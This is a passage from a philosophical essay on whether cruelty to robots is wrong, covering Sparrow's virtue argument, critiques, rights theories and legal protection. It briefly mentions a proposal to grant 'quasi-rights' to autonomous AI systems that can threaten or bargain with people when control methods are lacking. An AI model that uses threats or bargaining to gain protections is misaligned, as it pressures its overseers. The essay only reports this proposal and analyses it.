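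Lifelike design might eventually provide a different reason for the broader rule. If people could not tell robot dogs from real ones, someone who felt free to kick the robots would sooner or later kick a real dog by mistake. This danger would exist even if kicking robots had no effect on anyone's character. It also depends on how easy the mistake is to make, so it would justify being careful with an unclear shape in a dark street but not with a Pleo.

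## Whether cruelty to a robot is a vice even if nothing follows

The habits argument depends on how abusing robots affects people's later conduct, which nobody yet knows. Some philosophers avoid that question by arguing that someone who enjoys beating a whimpering robot is to that extent cruel, even if he never harms a person or an animal. This character argument is still human-centred, because the fault lies in the person and the robot has no claim on him.

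Sparrow has defended the character argument in several papers, partly for tactical reasons. In *Robots, rape, and representation*, Sparrow (2017) grants that the worry about spillover has considerable force, since advertisers spend billions associating products with pleasure, presumably because it works. But people have argued for decades about whether violent games and pornography change behaviour, and he doubts that an argument relying on such effects will convince anyone who doesn't already believe in them.

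### Three owners

Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes three people who abuse robots. One man buys a realistic robot dog to abuse. It can flinch, cower and cry out, and he beats it with growing rage until he "kills" it with a baseball bat. Another man owns a black robot butler and a white one. He is polite to the white robot but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it viciously. In the third case, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you, then sexually assaults it.

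Sparrow expects most readers to see something wrong in these cases, although no robot suffers and nobody damages anyone else's property. He thinks your former partner would be doing wrong even if you never found out. He argues that your distress can't be what makes the act wrong, because it is a reason to criticise your former partner only if the act is wrong for some other reason.

He finds that other reason in virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle. Virtue ethicists think people should cultivate good character traits, such as kindness and courage, and get rid of bad ones, such as cruelty. To judge an act, they ask what sort of person would do it. They also count thoughts, feelings and fantasies as part of a person's character. A man who is always polite to his successful brother may still be envious if he lies awake hoping his brother's business will fail.

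In steps, Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who habitually enjoys suffering, real or simulated, is to that extent cruel.
2. Someone who regularly enjoys beating a robot that acts as if it were in pain habitually enjoys simulated suffering.
3. So that person is to that extent cruel, whatever he does to anyone else.

The words "habitually" and "regularly" matter because a character trait is a lasting disposition, and a single outburst reveals little about it.

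Several cases that were awkward for the habits argument are easier to explain if cruelty is a vice regardless of its effects. The last person on earth would be cruel if she spent her final years enjoying the whimpers of machines. The nurse who hits her robot dog every evening would be cruel if she enjoyed its cries, however patient she was at work. Beating robots for pleasure would be cruel even if it reduced assaults. An engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance isn't enjoying its apparent pain, so the argument doesn't need an exception for engineers.

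If a lack of empathy explains why the same people often hurt both animals and humans, that weakens the habits argument but helps the character argument, whose supporters claim only that the same trait shows itself in both kinds of harm.

Some ordinary people reason in a similar way. In the study by Yang and colleagues, people discussing the mechanical spider mostly debated property and whether the robot could feel. With the more lifelike robots, the discussion turned to the abuser's character. One viewer thought that a person who wants to mistreat a robot would probably want to mistreat people too. Yang and colleagues also report that participants who scored low on a measure of moral progressivism tended to judge the abuser's character, while those who scored high thought more about the future.

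### Why kindness to a robot earns no credit

Sparrow thinks people can show real vice in how they treat robots, but not real virtue. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and speaks to it in a kind voice. He sees nothing admirable in this. He accepts that the practice might make the owner kinder to real dogs, but he denies that being nice to the robot is itself kindness.

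The first of his two reasons for this asymmetry is that virtue is more precarious than vice. There are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, just as there are more ways to be ill than healthy, so an apparent virtue is more likely to be a sham than an apparent vice is. Mistaking vice for virtue also does more damage than failing to notice a virtue. People are therefore right to be more suspicious of virtue, which is why they think attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder but don't think a failed attempt to help is nearly as good as helping. If the attempt to help was hopeless from the start, they begin to doubt that the person meant to help.

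Sparrow admits that this explains only why kindness to a robot deserves less praise. To show that it deserves none, he turns to practical wisdom, which Aristotle thought every virtue requires. A person with practical wisdom understands what makes a human life good, which aims to pursue in a particular situation, and enough about how the world works to achieve them. Kindness aims to make someone better off, and a wise person knows that nothing, including a pat, can make a robot better off. Cruelty doesn't require such wisdom, so on Sparrow's view a person can be cruel to a thing that cannot suffer.

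A neighbour who waters your plastic plants while you are away, thinking they are real, has still been kind. If she knows they are plastic, it is hard to say what she is doing, but it isn't kindness to the plants. Sparrow similarly allows that someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real animal may show real kindness to it, though he doubts that people would mistake today's robots for animals for more than a moment in ordinary circumstances. He also allows that a person who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may show genuine concern for dogs. The wince is a spontaneous response to what the robot represents, whereas patting the robot every day does nothing for dogs.

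### Coeckelbergh's reply

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, rejects the asymmetry. He argues that even if people condemn vice more readily than they praise virtue, it doesn't follow that they should. He wants them to praise kindness more, including kindness to robots, because praise encourages people to become virtuous. This is a fair point about praise, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's claim that treating a robot well isn't kindness.

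Coeckelbergh also argues that vice, like virtue, requires knowledge. A person who deliberately does wrong must know how to do it and understand why it is wrong. Sparrow can accept much of this, because he claims only that incompetence doesn't excuse vice. For example, someone who tries to poison another person but picks up sugar by mistake is hardly less wicked than if they had picked up the poison.

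Coeckelbergh also replies that people might learn to be kind to humans by being kind to robots, just as pilots acquire real skills in simulators. Sparrow has already granted that this is possible. Hours in a simulator make someone a better pilot, but they don't get any passengers to their destination. Whether practising on robots makes people kinder is also an empirical question about spillover, which the character argument was supposed to avoid.

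Coeckelbergh's stronger objection is that Sparrow is inconsistent. The character argument is attractive because it lets us judge the person without asking what the robot is like or what happens to it. But Sparrow asks both questions when he says that kindness to a robot isn't real because the robot cannot benefit. By the same reasoning, cruelty to a robot would seem not to be real unless the robot suffers.

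Sparrow answers that virtue must be directed at the world as it is, but vice need not be. This is coherent, and it fits the case of a would-be poisoner who uses sugar by mistake. But the poisoner thinks he has poison, whereas most people who beat robots know the robot can't suffer. Sparrow still has to explain how someone can be cruel while knowing there is no victim.

### Asking people what they think

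*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment on whether people judge as Sparrow does. The researchers wrote 40 short stories about people dealing with robots and graded them on ten levels, from least to most morally permissible. They randomly assigned each of 146 American adults to one level, about 15 per level. Each participant read four stories and rated the main character's courage, justice, prudence and temperance, then how permissible the behaviour was.

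The table gives average justice scores for four of the stories, on a scale from 1 to 10. The questions about justice included whether the person helps others when they need it. The last column shows how far each score is from 5.5, the middle of the scale.

| What the person does | Justice | Distance from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Rapes a humanoid robot that cries and resists | 2.10 | 3.40 below |
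| Trips a cleaning robot and laughs | 3.06 | 2.44 below |
| Shares an umbrella with a robot that cannot get wet | 7.86 | 2.36 above |
| Finds his robot the best repairs and teaches others robot care | 8.79 | 3.29 above |

People gave about as much credit for sharing the umbrella as they took away for tripping the robot, although Sparrow would expect them to give much less.

Wang and colleagues then plotted the virtue scores against the ratings of permissibility. If people condemned cruelty more than they praised kindness, the line should rise steeply at the cruel end and flatten at the kind end. A cubic curve fit best and accounted for about 50% to 55% of the variation in the scores. Wang and colleagues describe this curve as symmetrical and report finding no support for Sparrow's asymmetry.

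The shape of the curve is weaker evidence than this suggests. Every cubic curve is symmetrical about one point, but praise and blame match only if that point falls where people judge the behaviour to be neutral. Comparing a quadratic curve with a straight line gives better evidence. A quadratic curve can flatten at one end, as Sparrow would predict, but it accounted for at most half a percentage point more of the variation than the straight line. If the asymmetry were large, the quadratic curve should have done better.

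A large asymmetry could still have gone unnoticed, because the measure of permissibility was unreliable. It combined three questions, about how permissible the behaviour was, how right or wrong it was, and how much blame or praise it deserved. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how consistent such answers are with each other, was 0.288, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. That implies an average correlation between the answers of only about 0.12. The response scale may have confused participants, because it ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" even for questions such as "how morally right/wrong".

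Another problem with comparing two sets of ratings from the same people is that those who are reluctant to praise may be reluctant on both. Suppose they rate a cruel act four points below neutral for both virtue and permissibility, and an equally kind act only two points above neutral for both. They condemn the cruel act more strongly than they praise the kind one, but if one rating is plotted against the other, both acts fall on the same straight line through neutral.

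Many of the stories also involved humans. In one, a man removes a robot's safety limits and it injures a worker. In another, a man shuts a lift door on a robot pushing a baby in a stroller. People may have condemned these characters for what they did to the worker and the baby. Also, none of the four virtues was kindness, the one Sparrow wrote about.

Even a flawless survey could not show whether kindness to a robot is a virtue. Sparrow says his view is "how things should be", so if most people admire the woman with the umbrella, he can reply that they are mistaken. But he wrote mainly for readers who share his intuitions, and said his experience at conferences and seminars suggested that many people do. If most people don't, his explanation of the asymmetry will interest fewer readers, and he will need to persuade the rest that the asymmetry exists.

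### Damage to one's own character

Sparrow claims that abusing a robot can reveal a vice, and other philosophers add that it can create or strengthen one. In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue that social robots deserve moral consideration, which means treating them as a compassionate person would. They deny robots rights because people treat robots as tools and would not put a robot's preservation ahead of a human's rights. On their view, someone who abuses a robot first shows a defect of character, then makes it worse and sets a bad example.

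Cappuccio and colleagues think the main danger is a sense of entitlement. A social robot responds to its owner as if it recognised him as its master, obeys him whatever he does, and never judges him. He may come to enjoy this power and expect the same treatment from people. They even suggest that robot servants could corrupt their owner more than human slaves would. A slave's presence should make the master feel at least some unease, but an owner who knows his servants are machines has no reason to feel any.

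This mechanism differs from Kant's because it does not require anyone to override pity. A robot's obedience could spoil even an owner who never raises his voice to it. Cappuccio and colleagues admit that there is little evidence for this mechanism. Their argument doesn't require showing that the owner will harm others, but it still depends on the causal claim that owning a robot changes his character.

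Unlike Sparrow, they think people can cultivate virtues as well as vices through robots. They consider the objection that a wise person would remember that a robot isn't a person and treat it accordingly. They reply that much of a person's character consists of habits that form without deliberation, and that knowing the robot is a machine doesn't stop these habits from operating. Someone who trained himself to feel nothing for lifelike robots might lose some of his empathy for people.

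Cappuccio and colleagues give an example that is hard to reconcile with their reply. A worker dismantles old social robots, or tests new ones by kicking them hard as they walk, and gets used to seeing them as mere machines. Cappuccio and colleagues excuse him because he never formed a social relationship with the robots. But if habits form without deliberation, kicking lifelike robots all day should affect him too. If he is unaffected because he sees them as machines, then what people believe about robots does matter, as Sweeney argued.

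In *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, Toby Svoboda develops a related view from Kant's idea of duties to oneself. On the usual reading of Kant, cruelty to animals is wrong only because of its effects on other people. Svoboda objects that this would make kindness to animals no more than good advice. Kant describes a cold-hearted man who feels nothing for those who suffer but helps them from duty. Since this man fulfils his duties to other people without sympathy, those duties can't strictly require anyone to preserve sympathy.

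Svoboda therefore starts from a duty people owe themselves to become morally better. He argues that anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to an animal or plant weakens a virtue or develops a vice, and so breaks this duty even if they never treat a human worse. Harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial or the person could reasonably achieve that purpose with less harm.

Svoboda tests this on a "principled anthropocentrist", a man who tortures kittens for fun but has trained himself to draw a sharp line between humans and animals. The man is no more dangerous to people than before, so on the usual reading he has no moral reason to stop. Svoboda says he does have one, because he is eroding his own benevolence. But it is not clear what he is eroding if his benevolence towards people is unchanged and he never had any towards kittens.

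The argument is harder still to apply to robots. Svoboda's principle concerns harm to living things, and a dented robot isn't harmed in that sense. Critics might also call it selfish to spare a kitten for the sake of one's own virtue. Svoboda replies that benevolence requires sincere concern for others, so nobody can cultivate it with a kitten without caring how the kitten fares. This reply doesn't work for a robot, which doesn't fare well or badly. An owner who spares it to protect his own benevolence can care about himself and other people, but he can't care about the robot's welfare as the reply requires.

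### Can there be cruelty without a victim?

People usually call an act cruel because it makes someone suffer. Sparrow compares cruelty to a robot with attempted murder, which is vicious even though it fails. But a man who stabs a heap of pillows has attempted murder only if he thinks someone is asleep under the blanket. Most people who beat robots know they are hitting a machine. The comparison therefore condemns only those who wrongly believe the robot can feel.

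Sparrow has a better defence, which is that what a person enjoys is part of their character. A man who knows that his robot feels nothing may still enjoy its cries because they sound like real pain. He isn't trying to hurt anyone, but he likes the thought of someone being hurt. It seems reasonable to call that a cruel streak, so on this defence the vice doesn't require a victim.

But people also enjoy simulated suffering in films, novels and games. Some philosophers think a "magic circle" protects play and fiction from ordinary moral criticism, and Stephen Kershnar has argued that enjoying fantasies of immoral acts need not reflect badly on a person's character. Sparrow has some sympathy for the magic circle, because art would be fraught if every thought it prompted counted as a real belief or commitment. But he replies that people condemn racist representations, so they already accept that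 enjoying a fantasy can be wrong.

This reply shows that pleasure in fiction isn't always innocent, but not which pleasures are bad. Someone may enjoy a violent film for its suspense or a violent game for the skill it takes. Similarly, a person in a rage room may enjoy the noise of a robot breaking and pay no attention to its cries. Premise 2 of the character argument is true only of people who enjoy the apparent suffering itself. A man who kicks his robot because dinner is late shows a bad temper, as he would by kicking a door.

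The character argument therefore applies to fewer people than the habits argument was meant to, though it supports a firmer judgment of those it does apply to. It also isn't specific to robots, since someone could enjoy simulated agony just as much in a video.

### What the abuser has in mind

The case of the two butlers is persuasive because the robots appear to differ only in colour, so racism is the obvious explanation for why the owner beats only the black one. If the black robot had twice spilled boiling soup on him, there would be another explanation. In either case, onlookers infer his attitude from his behaviour, and they could be wrong.

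If he is racist, his fault is his attitude to Black people, which he happens to show through robots. A private diary full of racist abuse would reveal the same fault. Sparrow, in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, adds an owner who treats "male" robots well and "female" robots badly, and again the fault is in how he regards women. These are convincing examples of vice, but in large part because of what the owners think of real people. They don't show anything wrong with beating a robot that doesn't remind its owner of anyone.

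People may disagree about whether a robot represents someone. In his 2017 paper, Sparrow argues that the community decides what an act represents, much as speakers of a language decide what a word means. He considers a man who is attracted to woman-shaped robots because they are robots. Most people would still take sex with such a robot to represent sex with a woman, so on Sparrow's view it does, whatever the man has in mind.

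This helps explain how an act with a robot can express contempt for women even if the man feels none. But it is a poor guide to his character, which depends on what he thinks and wants. A tourist who makes a friendly gesture that is obscene in the local culture has insulted people, but he hasn't shown himself to be rude. Sparrow can criticise the act for its public meaning without attributing a vice to the person. But he also says that without a claim about effects on behaviour, the case against *enjoying* such representations has to rely on virtue ethics. That case depends on the man's own attitude, which the community's interpretation of the act doesn't determine.

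### From a fault to a penalty

Suppose a man enjoys his robot's apparent agony, and everyone knows it. It seems fair for his friends to criticise him or stop visiting. It is less clear that anyone may punish him, since courts don't punish other vices such as envy and vanity.

Cappuccio and colleagues don't want to censor what adults do with their robots in private, even when it may corrupt the adults. They doubt that any general rule could determine when destroying a robot is vicious, because that depends on the person's motives and circumstances. They contrast a man who collects sex robots to rape and torture them with one who does the same things in a supervised programme to overcome his violent tendencies. They think people become virtuous more by following good examples than by obeying prohibitions. They mention penalties as a possibility, but recommend guidelines for robot designers,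 employers, teachers and film-makers.

Sparrow also directs much of his criticism at designers. Building a robot for simulated rape takes engineers, money and time, so he thinks the project expresses far more contempt for women than one customer's use of the robot does. The project's purpose is also easier to establish than a customer's private thoughts, because the engineers have to program the robot to refuse and struggle. This criticism does not settle whether the law should forbid such products.

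Any law against abuse itself would have difficulty establishing motives. Sparrow discusses a young woman on a night out in Brisbane who kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head as it trotted towards her. He says that asking what sort of person would do that might give people a reason to control their tempers with machines, or a reason to give police and military robots "the boot". She may have been showing off, losing her temper or protesting against surveillance. A friend who was with her could probably tell which, but a magistrate could not tell from the dented robot alone.

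## Whether protection for our sake gives the robot a right

Suppose the magistrate in Brisbane knew that the young woman had kicked the robot dog out of cruelty. A fine might then be fair, but it would not follow that she had wronged the dog. On the habits argument, she owed it to other people not to harden herself, while on the character argument she showed a vice, whether or not she owed anyone anything. Several philosophers find both explanations unsatisfying because neither concerns what the robot is owed.

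### The wrong reason

Coeckelbergh raised this objection in 2010 while discussing virtue ethics, in a passage that Flattery quotes. He appealed to an intuition that the reason for giving something moral consideration should lie at least partly in that thing's own well-being or status, not in "our own well-being or our own moral status alone". He also worried that if I practise compassion to become a better person, one pet or one robot may be enough to practise on, and I could ignore what happens to all the others.

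The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon wrote in 2020 that the argument's "great weakness" is that "the object of morality itself is not granted any moral claim". He also counts this as a strength, because the argument works without assuming that robots have rights. He agrees with Darling about the robots of the near future. But he thinks robots capable of moral reasoning would deserve full moral rights regardless of how much society cared about them, and an argument about human habits could not explain why.

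David Gunkel made a harsher objection in 2018. He argued that Darling wants to protect robots "for our sake", so her proposal "remains thoroughly anthropocentric and instrumentalizes others". He meant that it centres on humans and treats others as mere tools.

This discomfort is easy to share when the victim can suffer. A father might tell his son not to hit his little sister because boys who hit their sisters grow up to hit their colleagues. He may be right, but the sister could fairly object that his reason ignores the harm to her. Many readers have the same reaction to Kant's remarks about the dog.

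Flattery replies that the critics ignore the habits argument's assumption that robots lack moral status. If robots do lack it, they are not "others" in any morally relevant sense, and there is nobody for Darling to instrumentalise. The father passed over a better reason, his daughter's pain. A piano has no feelings, so someone who tells a child not to slam its lid because the noise upsets the neighbours is not passing over a reason of that kind.

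This is a good answer to the charge of instrumentalising. Flattery goes slightly too far when he adds that nobody can fairly reject the argument for depending on its prior commitments. People may reject any argument if they have grounds for rejecting its assumptions, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject the assumption that moral status depends on properties such as sentience. But they can't say the argument's supporters overlooked the robot's lack of a claim, since Flattery agrees with Gordon that it has none. Whether that is a weakness depends on whether the argument is meant to justify restraint or rights.

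### To whom the duty is owed

In the strict sense, a right belongs to whoever is owed the matching duty, and that is not always the one who benefits. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a man who promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother. The mother benefits, but the man owes the duty to the friend, who can release him from it.

According to the interest theory, a being has a right when one of its interests is important enough to put others under a duty. An interest is something that makes the being's life go better or worse. A child has a right to food because going hungry is bad for the child. In *AI As a Moral Right-Holder*, Basl and Bowen (2020) apply this theory to AI systems and conclude that AI could hold rights only if it had interests or well-being, which current systems lack.

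A robot needs a charged battery and dry circuits in the same sense that a car needs oil, and changing the oil benefits the driver, not the car. Some philosophers, however, think that a thing can flourish without feeling anything. Arne Næss, who founded the environmental philosophy called deep ecology, held that even midges and ticks have a right to flourish. But Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, observes that such theories have been more useful for extending rights to animals and other parts of nature than to robots.

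If the robot has no right, perhaps the people protected under the habits argument do. Suppose a man kicks his robot in May and snaps at a waiter in June. The waiter can certainly complain about being snapped at, but it is less plausible that he had a right in May that the man not kick the robot. The kick only slightly raised the risk of rudeness for everyone the man might later meet, and no single person's interest in avoiding that risk seems important enough to justify controlling what the man does at home. The duty not to kick the robot may therefore be more like the duty not to litter, which people owe to the public in general.

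Hart favoured the will theory, on which having a right means controlling someone else's duty. A lender has a right to repayment because he can demand it, postpone it or cancel the debt. A Pleo cannot decide to cancel a duty. A manufacturer could program it to announce, "You may hit me," but that would not give it control over its owner's duty. If it had that control, its permission would release the owner, as a boxer's consent releases his opponent. On the habits argument, the permission matters only if it changes how the beating affects the owner. Someone who beats a robot that first gives permission and then whimpers may still be overriding his pity.

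Under the will theory, newborn babies have no rights, because they can't waive or demand anything. Many philosophers prefer the interest theory for this reason, though defenders of the will theory answer that adults can have strict duties concerning babies without the babies holding rights. Today's social robots don't qualify for rights under either theory. The table shows who would have a right under each theory and under Flattery's broader definition if the law protected everything in the left-hand column.

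| What the law protects | Interest theory | Will theory | Flattery's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn baby | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dog | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot dog that feels nothing | No | No | Yes |
| Historic building | No | No | Apparently yes |

Flattery's definition counts any protection that a community gives a being as a right, so the robot dog does have one, but it is hard to limit the definition to cases like this. A law against knocking down a cathedral protects the cathedral, and few would say the cathedral has a right. Flattery could answer that a cathedral is not a "being", but he would then have to explain why a robot is one, having already said that robots aren't others in the relevant sense.

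The right-holders in his own examples also meet more conditions than his definition requires. They include a tenant who uses a parking space and a scholar who is addressed as "Doctor" at university events. The tenant can complain about a stranger's car or let a visitor use the space, and the scholar can tell people not to bother with the title. Both have interests and can waive their claims, so they would pass either of the stricter tests.

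Flattery states his definition openly, and nobody has to use the word "right" strictly, but the choice of definition has practical consequences. Suppose researchers established that beating dogs and robot dogs had no effect on how people treat each other, and a legislature therefore repealed both prohibitions. On the interest theory, the legislature would have failed the dogs, who still have an interest in not being beaten, but not the robots. More generally, rights are supposed to apply even when overriding them would bring at least some benefits to other people. A protection that exists only to benefit humans does not meet this condition, because it loses its purpose as soon as humans would be better off without it.

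### Rights granted for other people's benefit

A human-centred reason can lead to a genuine right. A king might grant foreign merchants the right to trade in his ports only because he wants to tax them. Many countries let journalists keep their sources secret mainly because the public benefits from a free press. The merchants and journalists still hold these rights and can object when officials ignore them. Robots lack rights because they have neither interests to protect nor a will to exercise, not because we would be protecting them for our own sake.

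*Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) proposes rights on prudential grounds for increasingly autonomous systems that can threaten or bargain. It concludes that if people keep deploying such systems without credible methods of assurance and control, giving them a set of "quasi-rights" becomes a rational way to reduce the risk of conflict. Like the habits argument, this reason doesn't depend on whether the system can feel. But a system that can bargain might hold people to an agreement or give up one protection in exchange for another, which is much closer to what the will theory requires than anything a whimpering toy can do.

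Whether it is close enough depends on whether the system has a will or only behaves as if it had one. Sætra is sceptical about robots and assumes that their words and actions do not yet meaningfully represent preferences of their own. A sceptic can still support quasi-rights as a safety measure, much as people follow a routine to avoid setting off a badly designed alarm.

The law can also give rights to things without feelings, such as companies, which can own property and sue people. In *Who Has Rights?*, Sunstein argues that if AI lacks emotions, it lacks moral rights and should not be entitled to legal ones either. This inference seems to need another premise, since the example of companies suggests that lawmakers can have good reasons to grant legal rights to things without moral rights. Sætra accepts that the law could treat robots rather like limited companies if that served a social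 purpose, but warns against confusing legal status with moral status.

If a statute let a robot sue the person who kicked it, a human guardian would have to run the case. A child's guardian can ask what the child wants or what would be good for the child. The robot's guardian could ask neither question and would end up deciding by what was good for people, even though the robot was formally the claimant.

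### A robot that might feel pain

So far we have assumed, as supporters of the habits argument do, that the robot feels nothing. The wrong-reason objection becomes more serious if nobody is sure whether it feels anything. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that a household robot feels a beating as a dog would. Suppose its owner, a retired man who lives alone, beats it every night with the curtains drawn, and that this will never change how he treats people.

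The habits argument gives the man no reason to stop. It gave the nurse with the settled character no reason either, but her robot could not be harmed, and this one might be. Over a year, his 365 beatings cause as much expected pain as about 18 beatings of a real dog. The habits argument does not count that pain, because neither of its premises concerns what the robot feels.

If the beatings did make the man slightly ruder to his neighbours, the argument would protect the robot, but how strongly would depend on the rudeness. The protection would be no stronger for a robot that was probably in agony than for one that almost certainly felt nothing. A toy seal with large eyes and a pitiful cry would even get more protection than a plain steel box that might be suffering but gave no sign of it. If the owner disconnected the robot's loudspeaker, he would have no cries to ignore and might have less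 pity to override. The habits argument against the beatings would then be weaker, even if the robot could still feel them.

Flattery could fairly answer that the case lies outside his argument, which assumes that robots are not sentient. But that assumption limits the argument's usefulness. People may have to make rules about robots while others are still arguing about whether the robots can feel, and the argument would help them only with questions about the humans.

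A defender can add a separate precautionary duty not to hurt, without a good enough reason, something that may well be able to suffer. A hunter who fires into a rustling bush without looking is reckless, even if only the wind was moving it. If there was a hiker behind the bush, the hunter has also violated the hiker's rights, despite his uncertainty at the time. Similarly, on the interest theory, the household robot has a right not to be beaten if and only if it is sentient, whatever its owner believes. Doubt about whether it is sentient gives the owner a reason to be careful, but doesn't give the robot a partial right.

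It is harder to say how much care he owes, because the one-in-twenty figure was invented and there is no agreed method for calculating a real one. A sensible precaution needs some credible evidence of risk, as with Anderson's rule about "any chance" of harm to humans.

It also requires some idea of what to look for. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, asks what traits robots would need to matter morally and have rights, and thinks it is not too early to ask. Danaher's answer was to go by behaviour. That would protect a robot that behaved in every way like a dog, but not the steel box.

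Adding the precautionary duty therefore brings back the question of machine sentience, which the habits argument was meant to avoid. Defenders can still use both, applying the habits argument to robots that look as if they suffer and the precautionary duty to robots that may suffer, whatever they look like. But the precautionary duty isn't human-centred. It is closer to Anthropic's stated reason for letting Claude leave abusive conversations, which was that its models might have moral status.

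### Kantians who accept direct duties to animals

Some of Kant's followers think he gave the wrong reason for sparing the dog. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard argues that his ethics supports direct duties to animals, although he denied it. She starts with what people assume whenever they pursue something. A woman with a toothache seeks relief because the pain is bad for her. By treating this as a good enough reason to act and expecting other people to take it into account, the woman assumes that what is good or bad for her matters.

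Korsgaard then argues that the toothache is bad for the woman because she is a creature whose life can go well or badly from her own point of view, not because she can reason. A dog's life can also go well or badly from its own point of view, so if the woman claims that her own good matters on this basis, she has to accept that the dog's good matters too. Korsgaard agrees with Kant that only rational beings can make moral laws and hold each other to them. But she thinks those laws can also protect beings who don't make them, just as a parliament elected by adults can pass laws for the sake of children.

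Michael Cholbi, in *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, also thinks Kant's account fails to explain how people can wrong an animal. He argues that Kantians can accept direct duties to animals while keeping the main features of Kant's account of duties to rational beings. The direct duty he defends is an imperfect one, to promote animals' welfare. An imperfect duty sets an aim but leaves people some freedom over when and how to pursue it, just as people with a duty to help those in need can choose which charity to support. By itself, such a duty wouldn't obviously protect a particular animal from its owner, so it seems weaker than what Korsgaard defends.

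Neither argument extends to a robot that feels nothing. On Korsgaard's view, nothing is good or bad from the robot's point of view, and on Cholbi's, it has no welfare to promote. Both arguments could extend to a robot that felt pain, since neither depends on what a creature is made of. They could also give a Kantian some basis for the precautionary duty. If the retired man's robot can suffer, he owes it something directly, so he has a reason to take that possibility seriously.

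By Kant's original standard, rational beings have moral status whether or not they are human. Gordon uses this to argue that a machine capable of governing itself by reason would have dignity. A strict Kantian might then have direct duties to an unfeeling robot and none to a dog in pain. But the robot would have to adopt principles because it recognised them as binding, not just give sensible answers to moral questions. Such a machine would be very different from the toy dinosaurs and robot dogs that the habits argument was designed to protect.

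### Standing that comes from relationships

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think this search for the right property is misguided. According to Flattery, they argue that philosophers can't agree on which properties matter or on what words such as "consciousness" mean, and that nobody can be certain which beings have these properties. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025), they again criticise the traditional reliance on rationality, sentience and species membership, and propose starting from how people and other beings relate to one another.

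In 2021, Coeckelbergh used this approach to defend what he calls *indirect* moral standing, which a robot has because of the humans around it. Any one of four conditions is enough: mistreating the robot would show or damage a person's character, in others' eyes and in their own; somebody has become attached to the robot; the robot is a partner in some worthwhile game or work; or people seriously doubt whether the robot matters in its own right. The more fully a robot meets these conditions, the more standing it has.

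Protecting robots for our sake can involve more than protecting our moral habits. If a care robot comforts a patient in hospital, a visitor should not hit it, because the patient would be upset. This reason does not depend on how the visitor will later treat other people. But the visitor owes the duty to the patient, who could waive it by saying, "I'm tired of that thing, do what you like with it." On the will theory, the right therefore belongs to the patient. The same is true of a worker who needs a robot to finish a job.

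The condition about doubt is different because its justification is the possibility that the robot has a claim of its own. Coeckelbergh calls it indirect, since it starts from a human's doubt and not from the robot's properties. But someone who doubts whether a robot can suffer is worried about the robot. A pill that removed his doubts would end his worry, but it would not reduce the risk that beating the robot makes it suffer. The condition is therefore a version of the precautionary duty.

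Coeckelbergh's 2021 position looks odd given his 2010 objection, since under three of his conditions the reason for protecting a robot lies entirely in humans. He can reply that he offers indirect standing in addition to any direct standing a robot might have. He leaves open the possibility of direct standing, though he does not see how robots could have it.

He also gives an example of how a second-best reason can be useful. A woman living under an authoritarian regime has absorbed propaganda that a certain group of people are not really human. When she meets one of them, she begins to feel that she owes this person something. She may not yet be ready to accept the person as her equal, but her doubt or sympathy may be enough to keep her from doing harm. This is a good reason to keep indirect arguments in reserve, but it doesn't show that the person's rights depended on her sympathy, because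 harming them would have wronged them even if she had felt none.

Sætra's main criticism is that relational approaches are as human-centred as the theories they are supposed to replace. How humans see and treat a robot matters in these approaches, while what goes on in the robot is "seemingly irrelevant". He therefore turns Gunkel's complaint about Darling against Gunkel. He doesn't think human-centred ethics is necessarily bad, and suggests that relational theorists might admit to a weak form of it. But he points out that their "relationships" are peculiarly one-sided. The ethics of care, which also emphasises relationships, and relational ethics about animals both require each party to respond to the other.

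He illustrates the difficulty with PARO, the robotic seal. Someone who has grown fond of one PARO might have responsibilities towards it but none towards an identical PARO in the next room. Alternatively, every PARO might deserve consideration because people are *able* to bond with such robots. But then consideration would depend on a feature of the robot, its capacity to attract affection, and the relational theory would become a properties view again.

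Sætra also argues more generally that the way people relate to a thing depends on its properties. This is true, but it is a weaker criticism. A friend's jokes may explain how a friendship started without being the reason friends should help each other. Coeckelbergh similarly says that a robot's technical features help produce people's responses to it, while its indirect standing depends on those responses.

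Sætra's last objection is that people can feel they have a relationship with almost anything. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball, and many children are devoted to a blanket. If a person's feelings are enough, the volleyball and the blanket have moral standing. If they aren't, somebody has to decide which relationships count, and Sætra thinks this would be more a political decision than a discovery. Coeckelbergh thinks standing comes in degrees, so he can accept that the blanket has a little, and most parents already treat such blankets with care. But in the strict sense, they owe that care to the child.

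The retired man's robot is in a worse position than the blanket because nobody loves it. It has no part in anyone's work, and its owner has never wondered whether it can feel. Coeckelbergh suggests using moral imagination to extend concern beyond existing relationships, by asking whether people *could* imagine being attached to a thing or working with it. That test would extend concern to the robot behind the drawn curtains, but also to the volleyball in *Cast Away*, since millions of viewers have already imagined being its friend.

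## Which legal protections the argument can support

A legislature could protect robots without giving them rights, and most robots already have some protection as property. Anyone who smashes a neighbour's robot commits a crime in most countries and owes the neighbour compensation, so prosecutors would not have needed a new law to charge whoever dismembered hitchBOT.

Property law exists to protect owners, so it fits the habits argument badly. It forbids a thief to dismantle a robot for parts, though doing so makes nobody crueller. It lets an owner beat his own robot and invite his friends to join in. It also does little to prevent kicks and insults that leave no mark. A law based on the habits argument would have to apply to owners and their guests, and cover abuse that does no damage.

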